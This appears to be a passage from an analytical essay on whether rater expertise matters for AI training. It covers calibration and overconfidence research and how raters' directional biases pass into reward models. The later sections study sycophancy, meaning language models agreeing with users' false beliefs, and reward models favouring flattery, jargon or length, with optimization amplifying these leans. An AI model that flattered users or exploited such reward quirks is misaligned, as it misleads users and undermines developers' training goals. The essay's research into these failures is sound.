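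The published odds ratios make these preferences look stronger than they are. For quality, they are 0.13 for MFA-trained readers and 1.82 for general readers with prompted models, and 1.87 and 5.42 after fine-tuning. The analysis counts each choice twice, once as a win for the chosen passage and once as a loss for the other, and divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is therefore

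[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

General readers chose the fine-tuned passages 70% of the time, or at ordinary odds of about 2.3 to 1. Squaring those odds gives roughly 5.4. Mistaking 5.42 for ordinary odds would imply that readers chose the fine-tuned passages 84% of the time.

Fine-tuning changed the experts' choices much more than the general readers'. When fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o replaced the original, the AI's share of choices rose by 39 percentage points among MFA-trained readers and by 8 among general readers. The comparison is slightly uneven because the second round included only 30 of the 50 authors. Both groups now preferred the AI, though the general readers' margin was still significantly wider.

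The likely reason is that the MFA-trained readers were reacting to particular features of the prompted text. The more AI-like a passage was according to Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, the less likely they were to choose it, whereas the general readers did not penalize such passages. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the MFA-trained readers. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the link with clichés almost vanished. The experts' apparent preference for human writing was therefore at least partly a dislike of features that further training could remove. This makes the result more relevant to reward models, because one of two AI outputs may have more clichés than the other.

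The MFA-trained readers had written the human passages, so they weren't a neutral panel. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have recognized and liked the habits that writing programs teach. That could have inflated their initial preference for the human passages, but it can't explain why they later chose the AI passages.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with 131 lay judges and what appear to be the same expert judgments, so it isn't an independent replication. Before fine-tuning, experts favored the human text in 82.7% of cases and lay judges in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, experts favored the AI text in 62.2% of cases and lay judges in 68.9%. Each case is a pair of passages decided by a majority of three experts or five lay judges, and majority voting can overstate how much the judges agree. For example, if each expert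 independently chose the human text 73% of the time, a majority of three would choose it for 82% of pairs.

The lay judges' 44.0% is 66 out of 150 pairs, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. The evidence that lay readers preferred prompted AI writing therefore comes mainly from the larger study. Its size may also explain why it found a significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning and the smaller study didn't.

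The judges also explained their choices. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and discussed matters like the narrator's point of view and whether an image supported the theme. Experts also often objected to passages that explained too much. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace. Long sentences are a good reason not to enjoy the passage, but they don't make it a bad imitation, since Wallace is known for writing them.

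The readers also judged imitation, with the original passage in front of them. For prompted models, the general readers showed no significant preference for either version, while the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human one. The general readers may not have noticed the differences in style that mattered to the experts. The general readers preferred AI text only when asked which passage was better written.

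### When lay readers are the audience

General readers chose prompted AI writing 30 percentage points more often than MFA-trained readers did, but neither group made an error by honestly reporting its taste. For a story-writing tool built for the public, the general readers' choices are direct evidence of what users will like, and the MFA-trained readers are the biased sample. The reverse would be true for a tool aimed at literary magazines.

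The instructions also give the general readers some support. Everyone saw on-screen instructions to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency described as "natural and smooth writing". A reader who picked the smoother passage was doing as asked. An expert who rejected it for being full of clichés could argue that clichés are ineffective, but the instructions didn't mention originality.

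Lay readers can still be wrong about their own interests. Someone reading a news article translated from Chinese wants to know what happened, but can't see that a fluent sentence has changed the meaning. Most such readers would choose a different translation if they learned of the mistake. The same is true of a patient who prefers a clear, reassuring answer about a medicine and doesn't know that the dose is wrong. In both cases the preference is an error by the reader's own standard, so a specialist can correct it without imposing a different taste.

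A version of the same argument may apply to prose style, though style is harder. Chakrabarty and colleagues define clichés as phrases that have lost their impact through overuse, and a phrase seems more overused the more often a reader has seen it. A general reader judging one passage may enjoy an image that an MFA student has read a hundred times. A chatbot trained on that judgment could then repeat the image to millions of people, many of whom would soon be as tired of it as the student. The general reader's judgment would be right about the passage but still a bad guide for training. Researchers could test this by having general readers read AI stories every day for a month, then repeating the comparison to see whether their choices had moved closer to the experts'.

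Experts can also come to doubt their own choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were by AI. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. By that account, the writer had used something like the lay readers' standard and regretted it. But the regret may have come from learning that the passage was by AI. A fairer test would show writers the objections to a passage but not its source, then ask them to choose again.

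Developers can avoid part of the problem by asking general readers which answer they would rather read and asking specialists to mark the errors, as the professional translators did. Developers must then decide how heavily to weigh a given error against readers' enjoyment, which neither group's ratings can determine.

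## Judgments of probability

If a rater says an answer has a 70% chance of containing a dangerous mistake, checking that one answer can't prove the rater wrong. Researchers have to check many such estimates. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a rater is well calibrated, 70% of the answers they rate at 70% contain a dangerous mistake.

People can judge the probability of an event, such as a patient having pneumonia, or the probability that their own answer to a question is right. In the second case, they are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage of questions they get right, and underconfident if it is lower.

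Overestimating danger is easy to confuse with overconfidence. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 answers contain a dangerous mistake, and a rater gives every answer a 10% chance of containing one. The rater overestimates the danger by 8 percentage points. But if asked whether each answer is safe, the same rater would say yes with 90% confidence and be right 98% of the time, and so would be underconfident by 8 points. A study showing that novices are overconfident therefore doesn't show that they overestimate danger.

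The usual measure of calibration also hides the direction of the error. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, set out a formula that divides the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes into three parts:

average squared gap = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Suppose a rater judges 100 claims, half of them false. The rater gives 50 claims a 90% chance of being false, and 40 of them are. The other 50 get a 30% chance, and 10 of them are false. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of claims, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both probabilities are 10 points too high, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution measures how well the rater separates false claims from true ones. The actual rates of 80% and 20% are each 30 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The total score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. A rater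 who gave the same two groups 70% and 10% would be 10 points too low on both and would also score 0.17.

### How likely doctors think a disease is

Doctors tend to overestimate the probability of disease, and seniority makes less difference than one might expect. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners. The practitioners read descriptions of four patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians determined the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates before any test. Residents are doctors in training, and attending physicians are fully qualified.

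| Disease | Evidence | Residents | Attending physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 25% | 20% | 30% |

Morgan and colleagues summarize the overestimates as 2 to 10 times the evidence, but the residents' figure for breast cancer is at least 16 times too high. Counting a hypothetical test, the survey had 14 estimates, and the attending physicians' median was too high on all of them. It was closer to the evidence than the residents' median on seven, the same as the residents' on four and further from the evidence on three.

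Shrinkage towards 50% could turn a true 0.3% into an estimate of 5%, but it can't turn 42% into 80% because it never moves an estimate past 50%. The pneumonia patient had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds, so perhaps the practitioners were judging how closely her case matched pneumonia instead of how often such patients have it. They may also have inflated their estimates because missing a case of pneumonia seemed worse than treating one unnecessarily.

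Most of the error was already in the practitioners' estimates before the test. To update a probability, a doctor converts it to odds and multiplies by a likelihood ratio, which is 2.57 for a positive chest X-ray. An 80% probability of pneumonia is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by 2.57 gives 10.3 to 1, or 91%. A practitioner who started from 80% and updated correctly would still be far above the correct range of 46–65%. The practitioners' median estimate after a positive X-ray was 95%.

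Raters of AI outputs could make the same mistake. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's medical answers are dangerous, but a rater believes that 20% are. A warning sign that triples the odds should raise the probability from 2% to about 6%. This rater would raise it from 20% to 43%, even if they understood the warning sign perfectly.

Many practitioners also misread test results when they had all the numbers they needed. The hypothetical disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test caught every case but wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag the one who was ill and about 50 who weren't, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95% in all three groups, so the attending physicians' years of practice (a median of 11 among non-residents) did not help them.

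Senior doctors had a clearer advantage in estimating the probability of pneumonia among patients on ventilators. Soper and Albin (2023), in *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, surveyed 133 intensive care doctors at a hospital in Michigan. The probability for a typical patient was 16%, according to published research. Trainees gave a median estimate of 25%, which was significantly too high. Attending physicians gave 20%, which was not significantly different from 16% (p = 0.06).

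That is weak evidence that the attending physicians were unbiased, because there were only about 40 of them and a real overestimate could easily have missed statistical significance. But the evidence allows a range of 8% to 24%, so 20% might be right. The attending physicians were also significantly more accurate about how much symptoms and tests should change the probability, though the doctors as a group were poor at this. Thick, discolored secretions from the airway slightly *reduce* the probability of this pneumonia, from 16% to 12.6%, but the doctors' median estimate for a patient who had developed them was 34%.

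*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) found overestimates in every scenario given to 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The physicians had an average of 17 years' experience, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Their median estimate of the probability of cervical cancer before a screening test was 5%, compared with 0.01% based on the evidence. The 44 specialists were often slightly closer to the evidence than the general practitioners, but not always. After a negative X-ray, the specialists put the probability of pneumonia at 20% and the general practitioners put it at 10%, compared with 4.1% based on the evidence.

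One of the study's reference standards looks wrong. It puts the probability of COVID-19 at 45–56% before a test and 0.04% after a negative result, which is possible only if the test misses almost no infections. If the test missed even 10% of infections, a patient with a 56% chance of COVID-19 before the test would still have about an 11% chance after a negative result. The physicians' median estimate of 50% would then be about 5 times too high, instead of 1,250 times.

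Experience could also reduce noise and leave the bias alone. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, asked 68 residents in Chicago how common 24 diseases were among patients on their hospital's general medicine service, then compared the answers with the hospital's records. Third-year residents agreed with each other more than first-years did, but their average estimates were no closer to the records. According to the published averages for all the residents, they overestimated 18 of the 24 diseases, including all eight that affected fewer than 2 patients in 1,000. (The study compared different people in each year, so it doesn't show how any individual changed.)

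In these surveys, greater seniority or specialist training often reduced the overestimate, sometimes made no difference and occasionally increased it. No senior group typically underestimated.

### The hard–easy effect

When people judge how likely their own answers are to be correct, the direction of their error can reverse. In the standard test, people answer a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

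How hard a question is depends on who is answering. Suppose generalists and pharmacists judge the same 100 claims about drug interactions as true or false. The generalists get 60% right and the pharmacists 90%, but both groups are 75% confident on average, so the generalists are overconfident by 15 points and the pharmacists underconfident by 15.

People adjust their confidence to their accuracy somewhat, but not enough. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the percentage of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. In one of their studies, the psychology graduate students who knew the most were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and those who knew the least were substantially overconfident on the hardest.

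Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether people judge the limits of their knowledge better in their own field by giving psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both halves, and their calibration was no better in psychology. In this test, domain knowledge had no effect on calibration beyond its effect on accuracy. Pharmacists may therefore be just as overconfident as generalists if they see only claims they find difficult.

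The effect became well known through a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. They recall in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) that overconfidence gave way to underconfidence at about 80% correct in the earlier paper. Juslin, Winman and Olsson, in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), give the 1977 figure as about 75% and argue that the effect is largely a statistical artifact.

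### Is the effect real?

One of Juslin and colleagues' objections is that luck alone can produce a hard–easy effect. Four people who would each get 75% right in the long run, and who each state an average confidence of 75%, have no bias. On a short test, two might be lucky and get 80%, while the other two get 70%. The lucky pair would then look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky pair overconfident by 5. A researcher who plotted confidence errors against test scores would find a perfect hard–easy effect, because a lucky score raises the percentage correct and lowers the apparent overconfidence at the same time.

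Asking more questions reduces this problem. For someone who is right 75% of the time, chance typically moves the score by about 10 percentage points on a 20-question test, but only about 2 on a 500-question test.

Another objection is that the scale only runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who is guessing can't be underconfident and someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident. People also make slips in turning a feeling of certainty into a number, and these can only raise a number that should be 50% or lower one that should be 100%. This produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even if people judge their own knowledge correctly.

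When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of general knowledge questions and controlled for these two problems, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared. People's calibration also depended on whether researchers had selected the questions or drawn a representative sample, and difficulty alone didn't explain the difference. Selected questions can include deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A developer who tests raters on unusually misleading chatbot answers may therefore overestimate how overconfident the raters are in ordinary work.

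These objections matter less to a developer than to a psychologist. An apparent error caused by luck would disappear in a longer test, so nobody should correct a rater's probabilities because of it. But mistakes in using the ends of the scale affect the numbers the rater writes down. If a pharmacist's "90%" answers are right 97% of the time, 90% is too low for training purposes, whether the cause is self-doubt or clumsy use of the scale.

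Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study avoided much of the problem with luck by defining difficulty in advance. It used 500 questions about which of two places was more populous, which of two cities was further from a third, or which of two events came first. Difficulty depended on the ratio of the two numbers involved, so a question about cities of nearly equal size counted as hard. Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. Ten of the 12 untrained participants were underconfident on the easy questions, though untrained people were overconfident overall. The study did not remove the effects of the scale's ends, so it can't show how much of the pattern came from misjudged knowledge.

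### People who know about overconfidence

That study's main purpose was to see how people perform when they already know about these errors. Its eight experts had all read the research on calibration, and they included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. They were experts on probability judgments, not on cities or history.

| Group | Correct | Average confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
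| Untrained participants | 68.4% | 74.1% | +5.7 points |
| Experts on probability judgments | 75.0% | 68.2% | −6.8 points |

All eight experts were underconfident, while the untrained group was overconfident. The experts' miscalibration scores were no better than the untrained group's, because squaring the errors removes their direction.

The experts answered more questions correctly, so the hard–easy effect could explain part of the reversal, but probably not most of it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. An untrained group that got 75% right, as the experts did, should therefore have been slightly overconfident. The researchers' own explanation is that the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. This is plausible but far from certain, because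 there were only eight experts and they knew what the study was about.

Guideline training for AI raters could have the same result if it only warns them that people are usually too sure of themselves. Practice with feedback may work better. A third group in the study had taken 3 or 11 sessions of 200 questions, with individual feedback on their calibration after each session. When tested months later, they had the best calibration of the three groups, though this may be partly because the test was about as difficult as their training questions.

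The experts did adjust their confidence better to difficulty. When the percentage correct rose by 10 points, their average confidence rose by about 6 points, compared with 3.7 for untrained people. If the generalists and pharmacists in the earlier example adjusted as much as the untrained group, they would state about 69% and 81% instead of both stating 75%. Their errors would shrink to about 9 points, but one group would still be overconfident and the other underconfident.

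An average can also hide which answers people are too sure about. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. These findings are compatible, as some invented numbers show:

| | Correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
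|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 85% | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| Nonexpert | 55% | 72% | 70% | 71% | +16 points |

The expert's average is much closer to the right one, but the expert is more confident in each mistake. A developer who sent only low-confidence judgments for a second opinion would miss most of the expert's mistakes.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A rater who is asked for a range might be 90% sure that between 10 and 40 of a chatbot's next 1,000 legal answers will cite a case that doesn't exist. If a person is well calibrated, 90% of such ranges contain the true number. In most experiments, only 30% to 60% do, so people make their ranges far too narrow.

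McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that domain knowledge barely reduces overconfidence when people estimate ranges. For each of 40 questions, they asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals for a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. This helps separate the effect of knowledge from differences in age or education.

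When the answer was a percentage, experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that was not significant. When the answer was a quantity, the figures were 43% and 36%. This difference was significant, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect it arose because the students struggled with the very large sums in some of the industry questions.

On the percentage questions, the experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, so they contained the true answer no more often than novices' ranges did. For example, if the true answer is 50%, a novice might guess 30% and give a range of 15–45%, while an expert might guess 42% and give a range of 35–49%. Both ranges miss the answer, although the expert's is closer and more informative.

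The study shows that experts were too sure of their estimates. It doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, because it measured how far the middle of each range was from the truth but not in which direction.

McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' ranges to contain the answer about 75% of the time, which was higher than the actual rate. A developer who treated a specialist's 90% range as a safe upper and lower limit would be making a similar mistake.

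### Forecasts

In a study of exchange-rate forecasts that McKenzie and colleagues describe, experts predicted the rates and the direction of change better than sophisticated novices did. But the ranges in which each group had 90% confidence contained the true rate only 40% to 56% of the time. In another study, graduate students in finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when predicting changes in stock prices, although the two groups made very similar predictions. Knowing more about a field may increase confidence even when the outcome is hardly predictable.

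Weather forecasters did much better in the research that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed. They were quite well calibrated, and they had typically been stating probabilities for several years. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this experience might explain the result but noted that special instructions or the subject matter could be responsible.

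Generalists can also be well calibrated. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, 150 Israeli university students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students were not experts on foreign affairs and had no practice at stating probabilities, but their estimates closely matched how often the outcomes occurred, except at 0%, around 70%, and 100%. With only 15 events, a few unexpected outcomes could have changed this result for the whole group.

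This problem is worse for forecasts of AI progress, because one technical advance can decide many questions at once. Suppose AI researchers and generalist forecasters both give a 30% chance that models will pass each of ten professional exams by a certain date. If a new training method then lets models pass all ten, both groups will appear to have underestimated progress ten times, though they may have missed only one event. To tell whether one group consistently expects progress too early or too late, we would need forecasts that cover several years and developments with different causes.

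## Whether a reward model inherits directional errors

If raters with no medical training all give too much credit to medical answers that sound reassuring, will a reward model trained on their judgments do the same?

The argument that a reward model will inherit a directional error has four steps. First, the raters' judgments must record the error. Second, the reward model must be able to detect the feature behind it, and the data must include answers with and without that feature. Third, training must turn the raters' habit into a difference in reward. Fourth, optimization must pass that difference on to the language model, and may enlarge it. The argument is simplest for a uniform group of raters like this one, because mixed groups add complications.

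### Which errors each form of judgment records

Ignoring noise, we can write a rater's score for an answer as

score = merit + s + w × f

The constant s is the same for every answer, and it is negative for a severe rater. The feature f is 1 if the answer sounds reassuring and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the rater's lean, the extra credit they give for the reassuring tone. When the same rater compares answers A and B, what matters is the difference between the two scores:

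score(A) − score(B) = merit(A) − merit(B) + w × [f(A) − f(B)]

The rater's severity, s, cancels out when the same rater judges both answers, but the rater's bias toward reassurance remains whenever only one of the answers is reassuring. If a reassuring answer about chest pain deserves 3.0 and a cautious one deserves 3.2, a rater who adds 0.4 for a reassuring tone will score them 3.4 and 3.2, and so prefer the worse answer.

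| Rater's error | Comparison by one rater | Score | Harm flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every answer | Cancels | Remains | Remains, as a shifted threshold |
| Lean towards a feature | Remains if only one answer has the feature | Remains | Remains for answers with the feature |

A constant error in scores does less damage than the table might suggest. If every reward is half a point too low, best-of-N selection still picks the same answer, and reinforcement learning still pushes the language model in the same direction. The error matters when the developer uses a fixed cutoff, such as withholding any answer that scores below 2.

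A constant error can hide real differences when raters flag harmful answers. If the correct threshold is a danger of 5 out of 10 and a rater overestimates every danger by 2 points, the rater flags every answer with a true danger above 3. Two answers with true dangers of 4 and 8 both get a flag, so the flags don't train the reward model to score them differently. A rater who favours reassuring answers might instead underestimate the danger of those answers by 2 points, and so flag them only above 7 while flagging other answers above 5.

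### Whether the model can detect the feature

If every answer in the data were reassuring, the lean would cancel out of every comparison, as severity does. But real datasets contain pairs that differ in features raters respond to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from an early version of Skywork's training data. Raters chose an answer 65.5% of the time when only that answer used a list format, and 54.4% of the time when only that answer contained jargon. If the answers had been identical in every other way, the Bradley–Terry formula would turn these percentages into reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. But answers with lists may also have been better organized or more complete.

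To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. A second rewrite produced a plain version for comparison, so both versions had been through the same process. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored 100 such pairs for each feature, and people judged the same pairs.

On average, having more of one of these features correlated at +0.36 with winning a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with winning the human majority's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's. The opposite signs are more striking, because people on average slightly disliked the features that the reward models favored. Lists were an exception, as people and reward models favored them at similar rates.

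This does not fit the simple view that a reward model copies the direction of its raters' bias. Part of the explanation may be that the rewritten pairs and the training data were judged by different people. Most judges of the rewritten pairs were crowd workers recruited for the study, and they may not have shared the tastes of whoever labelled the training data, where jargon had a slight advantage.

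Length and lists are also easy for a reward model to detect, but the features that separate experts from novices may not be. Suppose pharmacists mark down answers that give a wrong dose, while lay raters don't notice the mistake. If the reward model can't recognize a wrong dose either, it can't learn which answers to penalize, and it might give much the same rewards whichever group it learned from. To benefit from paying pharmacists, a developer would need a reward model with some knowledge of pharmacology.

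Reward models can apparently miss even simple features of an answer that help predict raters' choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness. Given only the text, none reached 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best model reached 0.84 when the models were also given each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal.

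Oprea and Bâra also found that single features had weak effects in this dataset, while combinations had more influence. For example, raters might dislike long refusals without having a general preference about length. A developer who checked only whether longer answers won more often could miss such a preference.

### What training does with a lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference among raters becomes a difference in reward. They studied sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with a user's false belief. A mixed pair consists of one answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. Only mixed pairs contain information about whether agreement is better than correction, so the researchers summarized the raters' choices on those pairs in a single number, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

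B = average of log [P(raters choose the agreeing answer) / P(raters choose the correcting answer)]

A pair contributes +0.41 if 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, −0.41 if 40% do, and 0 if raters split evenly. The average gives more weight to answers the starting language model is more likely to write.

Shapira and colleagues proved that the gap between the reward model's average reward for agreeing answers and its average for correcting ones equals B, so agreeing answers get the higher average exactly when B is positive. For each pair, training brings the reward gap to the log odds of the raters' choices, as in the example where 73 of 100 raters chose answer A. The average gap is therefore the average of the log odds.

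The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can assign any reward to any answer. No real project meets these conditions, so the theorem describes the goal of training more than what training reliably achieves.

B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of their comparisons. Suppose a chatbot writes ten reassuring answers to questions about chest pain. Nine of them each beat a cautious answer 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to sleep it off and wins only 1% of the time. Reassuring answers then win 54% of mixed pairs. Each of the nine has a log odds of 0.41, and the tenth has −4.60, so B is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09. The reward model would give reassuring answers a slightly lower average reward than cautious ones, because the tenth answer's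 log odds outweigh those of the other nine combined.

B can also mislead if the Bradley–Terry formula fits badly. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the raters' preferences form a circle. The raters choose *b* over *d* 98% of the time, *d* over *c* 94% of the time, and *c* over *b* 64% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce those choices. B is +0.32, but the average reward is 0.07 lower for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones.

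A large enough B still guarantees a positive gap when the fit is imperfect. The value it must exceed is

ε / [δ × (1 − δ)]

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often raters choose each answer in mixed pairs, and δ is a limit such that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they all lie between 10% and 90%, and the average error is 2 percentage points, B has to exceed 0.02/0.09, or 0.22. Raters who chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in every mixed pair would just meet this requirement.

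### A preference is not always an error

In the sycophancy case, the user's belief is false, so raters who favor agreement are making a mistake. But a reassuring answer may be the right one, so a positive B could reflect either good judgment or a bias toward reassurance.

Measuring the lean requires a second value of B, for raters without the error. If we express merit and the lean w in log odds, then

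B = average difference in merit + w

Suppose that reassuring medical answers are on average 0.3 worse than cautious ones. Accurate raters would have a B of −0.3 and choose the reassuring answer in a typical mixed pair about 43% of the time. Lay raters with a lean of 0.4 toward reassurance would have a B of +0.1 and choose it about 52% of the time. A reward model that met the theorem's conditions would inherit the whole lean, so it would score reassuring answers higher on average than cautious ones, even though they are worse.

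If the lean were only 0.2, B would be −0.1. The reward model would correctly favor cautious answers on average, but by a third of the proper margin. A developer who looked only at the sign would miss the error. Comparing the size of the gap for each of two groups of raters is therefore a better way to find out whether rater expertise changes a reward model than checking whether either gap is positive.

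### What optimization adds

The language model now learns to write answers that earn high rewards. Shapira and colleagues describe the ideal result of this training with a parameter β, which is larger when the developer lets the language model move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward. The share of answers that have some feature then changes by

change in share = Cov(feature, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

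Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger values of e^(β × reward). Both the covariance and the average are taken over answers the starting model would write. Optimization therefore makes a feature more common if it is overrepresented among high-reward answers, and less common if it is underrepresented.

This can make a small lean much bigger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of raters who choose one answer 53% of the time when they should choose it 50% of the time, which produces a reward gap of about 0.12. Suppose the starting model writes reassuring and cautious answers equally often, and all reassuring answers have a reward 0.12 higher than cautious ones. With a β of 1, the optimized model would write reassuring answers 53% of the time, matching the raters' lean. With a β of 10, it would write them 77% of the time.

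The starting model matters too. If it wrote reassuring answers only 1% of the time, the same optimization would raise that to about 3%, because there would be few such answers to reinforce.

Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of drift, because the result depends increasingly on the highest-reward answers. For example, half of a model's answers might be reassuring, each with a reward of 1. The other half are cautious, and 1 in 20 of these is superb and has a reward of 5, while the rest have a reward of 0. Reassuring answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.25, and best-of-N selection with two candidates picks one about 73% of the time. With 100 candidates, at least one is usually a superb cautious answer, so the share of reassuring answers picked falls to 8%. A developer who tested with only a few candidates could therefore be wrong about the direction of drift with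 many.

### The evidence from sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models favor agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each question, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Correcting answers had the higher average reward on most questions, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of questions in each model.

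The researchers then used best-of-N selection on answers from another language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the average reward favored agreement, and less often on questions where it favored correction.

This is good evidence for the step from reward to behavior, though not a very demanding test, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. It provides little evidence about the step from raters to reward, because the researchers didn't measure the choices of the people whose comparisons trained the reward models. They therefore couldn't check whether B was positive on the questions where agreement had the higher reward.

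The tilt may also come partly from style. The language model wrote one set of answers under instructions to support the user and the other under instructions to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have been more encouraging or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment.

The experiment tested sycophancy, not expertise, but it suggests one way expertise could matter. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may favor an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's misconception. A rater who also believes that muscle turns into fat would see the correction as a mistake. Physiologists would seldom share that belief, so we might expect a smaller B from them on questions about the body, but no particular advantage on questions about defamation law.

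### Errors that the model cannot predict

One objection to the whole argument is that a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so individual mistakes should average out. Several experiments seem to support this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the trend the theory predicted, though slightly less closely.

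But the mistakes in these experiments did not systematically favor one kind of answer. Consider 1,000 mixed pairs in which raters should choose the reassuring answer 430 times. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the reassuring answers gain 57 wins and lose 43, for a total of 444. If 100 labels are wrong and every mistake favors the reassuring answer, the total is 530. The labels are 90% accurate in both cases, but only the second set would teach the reward model that reassurance is better.

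Random labeling errors can also weaken a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the HH-RLHF comparisons before training reward models. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed. The Bradley–Terry method may be especially sensitive to label errors. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), it did better than an alternative based on ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but lost more performance as errors increased.

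The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This result is worrying because a directional bias mainly changes the outcome of close comparisons. An extra 0.4 for a reassuring tone can decide between answers that deserve 3.0 and 3.2, but not between answers that deserve 2 and 4. Wu's test was harsher than a real bias, though, because it reversed every close pair, while a bias would reverse only those in which the worse answer had the favored feature.

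Close comparisons may be common, since the 50 crowd workers in Wu's study agreed with the existing labels on pairs from the same dataset only 56.1% of the time. Asking raters to explain their choices wouldn't necessarily reveal a directional error. When Wu secretly presented the participants' rejected answers as their choices and asked them to justify those choices, they objected in only 9% of cases.

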